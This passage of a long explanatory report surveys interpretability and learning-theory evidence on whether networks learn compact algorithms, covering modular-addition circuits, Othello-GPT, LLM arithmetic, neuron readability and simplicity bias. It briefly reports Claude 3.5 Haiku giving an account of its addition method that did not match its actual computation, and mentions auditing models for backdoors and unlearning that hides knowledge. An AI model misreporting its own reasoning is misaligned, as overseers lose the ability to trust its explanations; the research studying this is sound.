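Here L is the solution's average error on the examples, and λ measures its effective complexity, which is low when many nearby weights work equally well. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F.

Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and an average error of 0.101, and a complicated one has λ = 100 and an average error of 0.100. With 10,000 examples, the complicated solution gains 10 points from its better fit but loses about 829 for its extra complexity, so the simple one scores better. With 10 million examples, it gains 10,000 points and loses only about 1,450, so the complicated one scores better. A simple law of learning can therefore favour complicated solutions once there is enough data, which suits a middle position between the two views.

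Singular learning theory (SLT) needs the learning procedure to be simple enough for a compact law to predict its results, but the solutions themselves don't have to be simple. Wentworth thinks that SLT, or something like it, is probably a necessary foundation for understanding what networks learn. Others doubt that it describes real training. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* grants that the mathematics is rigorous in a certain regime, but argues that its use is limited because real networks are finite and have a very large number of dimensions.

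A reply to Wentworth's 2025 update raised another objection. An ideal Bayesian learner weighs every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent uses only local information and moves in small steps. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place. The reply estimated that finding it takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps, where c depends on the training method, though this was a rough estimate that its author had not fully worked out or tested. If c is 0.1, that is about 10^43 steps. If training can instead assemble the solution from twenty pieces of 50 parts, each useful by itself, the estimate falls to about 3,000 steps. Real training would then favour solutions it can reach in small, useful stages, whatever their total complexity. If this is right, researchers could still use λ to measure trained networks, but they would need another theory to predict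 which networks training will produce.

### What would count against each approach

Each approach would have to give up its main hope under different conditions.

| Approach | Claim it needs | Observation that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | A well-defined ideal of rationality exists, or at least a theory of agents precise enough to build on | AI systems become far more capable without fitting any idealised model of an agent better |
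| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | The ideal still makes sense for agents with limited computing power | Mathematicians prove that no practical agent can meet a useful standard across realistic environments |
| Natural abstractions | The learned solution is simple when described in the right concepts | Different networks predict the same world equally well with concepts that have no translation into each other |
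| Christiano's plan | The learning procedure is simple, and people already have most of it | Powerful AI depends on a new kind of method, or aligned versions always lose much of the capability |
| Shard theory | The learned solution is not simple where values are concerned | Networks reach one consistent goal regardless of the order of their training |
| Character training | The learned solution is simple in one respect: a few dispositions govern many situations | Models behave well in situations like those in training and no better than before elsewhere |
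| Mechanistic interpretability, in its ambitious form | The learned solution has a description short enough for people to use | Accurate explanations turn out nearly as long as the list of weights |
| Singular learning theory | The learning procedure is simple enough for a compact law to predict its results | Measured complexity and error fail to predict which solutions real training reaches |

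## Do trained networks compute with general algorithms or with many special rules?

Researchers can test whether a learned solution is simple by taking a trained network apart to see how it produces its answers. They have done this for a few small tasks, mostly arithmetic and one board game, where they already know a compact, correct method. The results are mainly evidence about whether the learned solution is simple. They provide a little evidence about whether ability is general, and almost none about whether an ideal of rationality exists.

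### A clock with 113 hours

Modular addition works like a clock, which starts again after twelve, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do modular addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network was a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. In transformers, the type of network behind current language models, attention steps move information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons process it at each position. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

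The network soon got every training sum right and most of the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking". Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the trained network computes.

It first places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers in a way that matches two identities from school trigonometry:

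cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This amounts to turning a clock hand by a and then by b. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c based on cos(w(a + b − c)). When c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 on this clock. On the circle with k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, because a step of 8 hours moves the hand almost exactly once around. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

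Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the error much larger, while keeping only those five cut it by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas, each using one frequency, and accuracy did not change. This is strong evidence that the network computes with a short, general algorithm, and that what the algorithm leaves out is mostly noise.

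The algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on the test sums hardly moved. The memorised answers faded afterwards. The network learned to generalise only when training included weight decay, which keeps weights small, or something similar. The compact solution therefore replaced memorisation partly because the researchers had penalised large weights. The analysis also took a lot of work by hand, even though the network does only one thing.

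### Pizza and other methods

Similar networks don't always learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do addition on a 59-hour clock. Some learned the method above, which the researchers call Clock. When the researchers kept the attention step the same for every input, the network learned a different method, which they call Pizza.

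Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and 10 and 6. The midpoints of all three pairs lie on one line, which runs from 2 through the centre to 8. Every other total has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

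The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. The network makes up for this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

The Clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. As Zhong and colleagues strengthened the attention step, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some seemed to use both.

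Many networks used neither method. Among the transformers that got every sum right, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. These percentages are not reliable estimates for ordinary transformers, because many of the networks had artificially weakened attention and the test for a clean circle was strict.

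How varied these methods seem depends partly on how one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some networks use three to eight frequencies and others use about half as many as the clock has hours, but proposes that one abstract algorithm covers them all. Clock and Pizza have a lot in common, since both put numbers on circles and read the answer from an angle.

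Modular multiplication shows more clearly how much the description matters. Earlier researchers had looked for frequencies in networks that multiply, found nearly all of them present, and suspected a messier algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. On a clock with 7 hours, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, for exponents from 0 to 5. Multiplying 4 by 5 then amounts to adding their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so exponent 9 gives the same result as exponent 3, which is 6. This matches ordinary multiplication, since 20 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

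This is an example of Wentworth's warning that a bad description can make an object look complicated. People should therefore be more cautious about concluding that a network is a bag of heuristics. However, mathematicians already knew this way of turning multiplication into addition, but nobody has a similar candidate algorithm to test for most of what a language model does.

### Othello-GPT

In 2024, a group of students described Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights, trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network is never shown the board, but a probe can read the state of each square from its internal activity.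 The students wanted to know how the network computes the board from the moves, and the legal moves from the board.

One neuron applies roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. The network's internal record of a square often switches back and forth over the first few layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

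The step from the board to the legal moves is tidier. A move is legal if it matches one of 1,036 patterns, each made up of an empty square, a line of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. Single neurons in three of the layers detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6% by a looser standard. A neuron usually responds to several patterns, all of which make the same move legal.

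The students then switched these neurons off. In the middle layers, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities of the legal moves. The effect in the middle layers is specific but small, which could mean either that many neurons contribute to each prediction or that the network relies mostly on something else. The students could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only independent heuristics. In about one case in 10,000, the network's top choice is an illegal move, which a program with the rules of Othello would never choose.

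Someone replying to the students asked whether a neater algorithm was available to the network. People follow a game by updating the board after every move. To work out which discs the thirtieth move flips, they need the board after the twenty-ninth, which depends on the twenty-eighth, and so on. A transformer can't do this in eight layers, because the finished board for one move exists only in a late layer, too late for the layers that work out the next board. The network therefore has to use half-finished estimates of the board, and rules that are probably right are a natural way to make them. The same person also doubted that general rules would save much, because the network would still have to apply each one separately at every square.

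If this is right, Othello-GPT mostly shows what fits into eight layers, and is weaker evidence about what training produces when a short algorithm is available. The students also cautioned that their network may be much too large for its task, which would leave room for many special rules that would not fit in a smaller network.

### Heuristics or a helix

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else, so they are closer to the systems that alignment researchers worry about. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* covers four of them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3. To find which parts of a model matter for arithmetic, the researchers ran it on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one part with its activity during another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the probabilities of the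 two answers changed. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for correct answers.

One of these neurons responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern cut accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and cut it by less on other problems.

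Pythia's training also differed from the clock network's. The heuristics already accounted for most of Pythia's success at the earliest stage when it was good at arithmetic, and they gradually reached their final form with further training. The researchers saw no sign of another mechanism replacing them.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined nearly the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and came to a different conclusion. It found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix, made up of a straight line and four circles. The line represents a number's size. The circle with a period of 10 represents the last digit, since numbers such as 3, 13 and 23 share a position on it. The other circles have periods of 2, 5 and 100.

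In GPT-J, attention steps first bring together the helices for the two numbers, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's internal state for a number with the closest fit on the helix. This kept 86% of the original's effect on the score of the correct answer, while a polynomial fit with the same number of terms kept 37%. They concluded that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm.

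But they could not isolate the mechanism that turns two helices into one. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities, as the clock network does. They know the inputs and outputs of this central step, but the step itself could still consist of many special rules.

The two papers may be describing the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could approximate the input to an important neuron as a sum of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the wave with period 2 dominated, the neuron would respond to even sums. If the wave with period 10 dominated, it would respond to sums with certain last digits, and if the wave with period 100 did, to a broad range of sums. The other paper would class all of these as heuristics, and it treats wave-like features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

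The helix makes the description much shorter, but it has limits. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, with a sharp break at 100. It correctly answers only 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of numbers up to 99. Llama 3.1 8B gets 98.0% right, yet the helix for the sum seems to matter less in that model. On three of five other tasks, including division, the helix explained the model's behaviour less well than a general-purpose statistical summary did. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that Clock could be one of several methods running in parallel. There is good evidence for a compact way of representing numbers, but much weaker evidence for a complete compact algorithm.

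### 36 + 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a trace of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* explains their method, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable component trained to imitate those parts. The researchers can then follow how the component's features (patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable property) influence each other and the answer.

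The model splits the problem between two paths. One path estimates the size of the sum by combining features for "near 36" and "near 60" into a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. This second path resembles the table of single-digit sums that children memorise.

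The two paths give the answer only in combination. Suppose the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. Those are ten consecutive numbers, so each last digit occurs exactly once, and only 95 ends in 5. The rough path doesn't have to be very precise. If its estimate of each of the two numbers is within 2, its estimate of the sum is within 4, which leaves nine candidates with different last digits. The model also never has to carry a 1, because the rough estimate already includes it.

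When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. But when the researchers traced how it had computed its answer, they found the same two paths as before. Haiku had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had separately learned to add.

The model also uses its memorised rule for adding two digits in contexts that look nothing like a sum, which is modest evidence for the claim that ability is general. The feature for 6 + 9 is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes must end at minute 45. It is also active in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model predicts that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers swapped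 the feature for the one that handles 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Other models also seem to handle digits separately. When two numbers up to 999 differ in a single digit, Llama 3 8B picks the larger one 94% of the time if that digit is the units and 92% if it is the hundreds. A model that compared overall sizes should be much more accurate when the hundreds differ.

The researchers traced the computation in a replacement model, so the trace may not match what Haiku does. They checked some of the links by intervening on Haiku, as with the journal, but Anthropic describes the method as revealing only part of what happens inside the model.

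### Centimetres and metres

Although 110 is a larger number than 1.2, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. The exact way to compare the two lengths is to convert both to the same unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion weights, to compare lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

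The models compared two quantities well when one was much larger, and worse as the two became closer. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer. When one Qwen3 model compared metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

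Those cues fail on close cases. In both "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m", the first number is larger and the second unit is larger. Someone who used only these two facts would have to pick the first length in both questions or the second in both, and would get one wrong.

Statistical prediction can't show what a model computes, so Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal activity. When they changed the parts that best matched the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, the models' answers shifted as expected. Changing the parts that best matched the two converted lengths worked less well but still better than chance, so the models contain some information about those lengths. The researchers warn that they compared a limited set of explanations, and that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

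### When rules add up to an algorithm

Sasaki and colleagues call a rule for comparing quantities a heuristic if, used alone, it gives the wrong answer in at least one case. If we apply the same definition to addition, both of Haiku's paths are heuristics, although together they can give the exact answer. The school method also depends on memorised sums, but it counts as an algorithm because a carrying rule combines them. So to tell whether a network has an algorithm, researchers need to know how its memorised rules fit together, as well as what they are.

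A useful test of generality is how much longer the description of an algorithm has to get when the task grows. The formula for the 113-hour clock would also work for a 1,000-hour clock, given suitable frequencies. Haiku's two paths are less flexible. To add three-digit numbers the same way, the rough path would still have to get the sum right to within about 4, but sums could now reach nearly 2,000, so its relative precision would have to be about ten times higher. Otherwise the model would need another path for the tens digit. Othello-GPT's rules do worst on this test because each applies to particular squares, so a larger board would need many new rules.

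The 1,036 patterns for legal moves can still be described briefly, because they all follow from the rule about trapped discs. There are 336 along the rows, 336 along the columns and 364 along the diagonals. A few lines of code would generate them all, although the network seems to store them separately. The network's rules for working out who owns each square are harder to compress, because they are unreliable and depend on later corrections. Predicting the network's rare illegal moves would require those details, and the rules of Othello would not help. This is a problem for alignment, where rare failures often matter most.

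### Small models and frontier models

None of these studies traced a frontier model of late 2026, and there are several reasons to doubt that the details carry over. One is that models can split up their input differently. The models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* treat a number such as 226 as a single unit of text, so they never get its digits separately, which the school method requires. The paper says that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 9B does read single digits, so it must have some extra way of combining them. They also think that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. Another reason is that the results depend on what the researchers expected to find, because people chose the patterns that the automatic procedure looked for. A neuron that does something unfamiliar would have ended up among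 the unexplained 9%.

A bigger difference is that many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sasaki and colleagues examined some outputs from a version of Qwen3 that does this. It often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions as a check, but for easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger. Their other experiments do not cover this kind of reasoning.

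A model that reasons in writing could follow a general algorithm even if its network is a bag of heuristics. Suppose it adds two numbers by writing out the school method one column at a time. At each step, it only needs a rule such as the one for 6 + 9 and a record of whether to carry. The written method would work for numbers much longer than any in its training data, as long as the model kept applying the steps correctly. Circuit studies that find heuristics inside the network would therefore not show that the whole system lacks a general method. But the written steps would not prove that it has one either, because Haiku's account of carrying the 1 described correct arithmetic that the model had not used.

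## If individual neurons can be understood, is the whole network simple?

In several of the networks above, researchers could say what a single neuron does, such as raising the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Many researchers used to think such neurons were exceptions. In 2026, several groups argued that most neurons in current language models do something people can describe. If so, it is much easier to study a network piece by piece. But a network made of understandable pieces can still have no short description.

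### Why neurons looked unreadable

Early studies found "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated inputs. A famous one, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of such neurons, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, though the most natural unit of computation in a network, is not a natural unit for people to understand.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having unrelated concepts share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. Suppose one neuron's activity gives a horizontal position and the other's gives a vertical position, and the five concepts are directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The network reads a concept by measuring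 how far the combined activity points in its direction. If only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog" and cos 72°, or about 0.31, for the concepts on either side, so "dog" is easy to distinguish from them.

The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If "dog" and "heart" lie on either side of "apple" and both are present, the reading is 0.62 for "apple", which is absent, and only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart". But such clashes may be rare. If each concept appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, any given pair appears together in only one text in 10,000. A network might gain more from the extra concepts than it loses from occasional confusion. Researchers, however, cannot interpret either neuron by itself.

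Superposition is hard to confirm in a large model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call it a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions that cut across neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. Many have used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal activity of the first. It turns a list of activity levels h into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

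|h − D(z)|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where D(z) is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The hope is that each entry in z will correspond to one concept. Researchers have extracted millions of features from language models this way, and many are easier to understand than neurons.

It is less clear that the models compute with these features. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a model's activity at just one layer with the rebuilt version usually makes it predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

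Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

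These results don't refute superposition, since the artificial data had superposition by construction and the autoencoders still missed most of it. But they show that researchers can extract readable features from a network without finding the parts it uses. One advantage of studying neurons is that they certainly exist in the network.

### The case for neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activity, the model preferred the correct verb nearly as strongly as before. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used a layer's output, which already mixes its neurons'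 contributions. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The researchers also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states, but suppressing the "state" group did not change its first choice. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

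In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original example of superposition in 2019, in which an image network seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it. Cammarata also retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Smaller versions had coarser concepts instead of packing unrelated things together. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

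According to Cammarata, most of the remaining strange neurons start with one job and grow outwards from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined unrelated things at random. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign, called a pole, can have its own job. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

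In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, released in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token (a word or part of a word). In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single kind of job or one that accounted for nearly all their effect, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

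They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with any particular neuron. It would be harder to tell passages that activate a neuron from others on almost the same subject.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and raises the score of "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or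 less. Neurons could still do different jobs on different occasions, but this result removes much of the reason to think of a typical neuron as an arbitrary mixture.

### Larger models use more neurons

The figure of 320 neurons came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The test measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in all four families of models without experts.

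| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The test allows each model's loss to rise by 2.9%. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the neurons they keep have to preserve better predictions. Part of the increase in neurons kept may reflect how much more the larger models have learned, so it does not show that a larger model needs more neurons to do the same task equally well.

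The original figure also left out one expert that the model uses for every token. Once inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from about 8% to about 18%, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The group had not yet checked whether this happens in the model that Goodfire tested.

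### Readable parts and compact wholes

A neural network could be like a telephone directory, in which every line is easy to read but no short rule generates the numbers. By the figures above, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If each could be described in a 20-word sentence, the descriptions would fill about 53,000 pages. The model's 27 billion weights, at 500 to the page, would fill 54 million pages. Making the description a thousand times shorter would be a great achievement, but the shorter version would still contain about a million rules.

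Even those pages would leave out how the neurons affect each other. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons to recover just over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb on one point of grammar. Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

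A network can also be compact without being readable. The networks that multiply on a clock were unreadable until someone sorted the numbers by exponent. So the neuron studies don't count against the simple-principles view either. To show that a language model is compact, researchers would need a rule they could use to predict what its neurons do before examining them. The clock formula does this for most neurons in the network that adds, and the rule about trapped discs does it for Othello-GPT's move patterns, but nobody has found such a rule for a whole language model.

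Cammarata's image networks suggest that larger networks use their extra neurons to make finer distinctions, so that one car neuron becomes many neurons for particular cars. This fits the heuristics view for facts about the world, but skills such as planning or proving theorems could still rely on a compact method spread over many neurons that each look like a special case.

The neuron studies therefore show that many parts of the learned solution can be understood, but they don't settle whether the whole solution is simple. They offer only a hint that the learning procedure is simple, which is Cammarata's idea that neurons grow by extending one concept to its neighbours. They have no bearing on whether an ideal of rationality exists, and they don't show that ability is general. The "John" neuron works for both computer security and the Bible, but the two subjects share only a name, not a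 method of reasoning.

### What readable neurons offer alignment

An auditor can find something wrong with a model without having a compact theory of it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron before retraining. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

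Shone and Dunlap's most useful result for safety may be about "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. If a model fails every question about hacking, its answers alone can't show whether it has lost the knowledge or is only failing to use it. They concluded that most of the methods they tested hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and analyzing neurons helped them show how.

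Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on uses that could help within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour and finding its causes. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models write.

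Readable neurons are less helpful for predicting what a model will do in a new situation. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on unfamiliar material, including nonsense text, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to defeat its safety training. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on all of these. Average loss can hide such failures, because a neuron that matters in one conversation in a million hardly affects it. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% of them are not understood, that is 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

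## Does training favour the simple law behind the data?

Studies of circuits and neurons show what particular networks have learned. Learning theorists ask more generally whether training has an inductive bias towards simple solutions. If it does, we might expect a network trained on data that follow a simple law to recover that law.

### Random networks and short descriptions

A network that takes seven yes-or-no values and gives one yes-or-no answer has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. A list of 128 zeros and ones therefore fully describes the function it computes, and there are 2^128 such functions. If researchers train the network on 64 of the inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions get all 64 right, one for each possible set of answers to the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than a coin toss on the remaining inputs. Trained networks often do much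 better, although they have enough weights to represent almost any of these functions.

One explanation is simplicity bias. If someone sets a network's weights at random, without any training, the network still computes some function f. The probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially with its description length:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is an estimate of the description length of f, usually based on how much a compression method shrinks the list of outputs. The constants a and b depend on the type of network but not on the function. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of description lower the upper bound on the probability by a factor of about 1,000.

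Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived this bound in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* for any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs. For a network, the inputs are the weights and the outputs are functions. Running the procedure on every input gives the probability of each output, and each output can then be assigned a codeword, with shorter codewords for likelier outputs. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs a codeword of about ten bits. The procedure and the codeword together describe the output, so a likely output must have a short description.

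The argument assumes a simple, nonlinear procedure with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. It also assumes that the outputs don't resemble the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression method can't shrink. Dingle and colleagues found the predicted pattern in models of RNA folding and of daily biological rhythms. They did not find it in a procedure based on a large table of random numbers, which has no short description.

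The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so simple functions can be rare too. It also doesn't prove that networks are biased at all. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) acknowledge in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the theory gives only the form that any bias will take. They therefore tested a small network with seven inputs, using up to ten billion random settings of its weights. They found that all the functions that came up often were simple, and estimated that the probabilities of different functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, nobody has a general rule for which systems will behave this way.

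### Weakening the bias

These experiments left open whether simplicity bias is the reason that networks generalise, because researchers could not change the bias and see what happened. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed it by using a type of network in which drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakens the bias. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was complex.

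Mingard and colleagues estimated that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. This was not enough because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with description length K grows as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to be simple or complex. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions with K = 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions with K = 50, since 2^(0.2 × 50) = 2^10.

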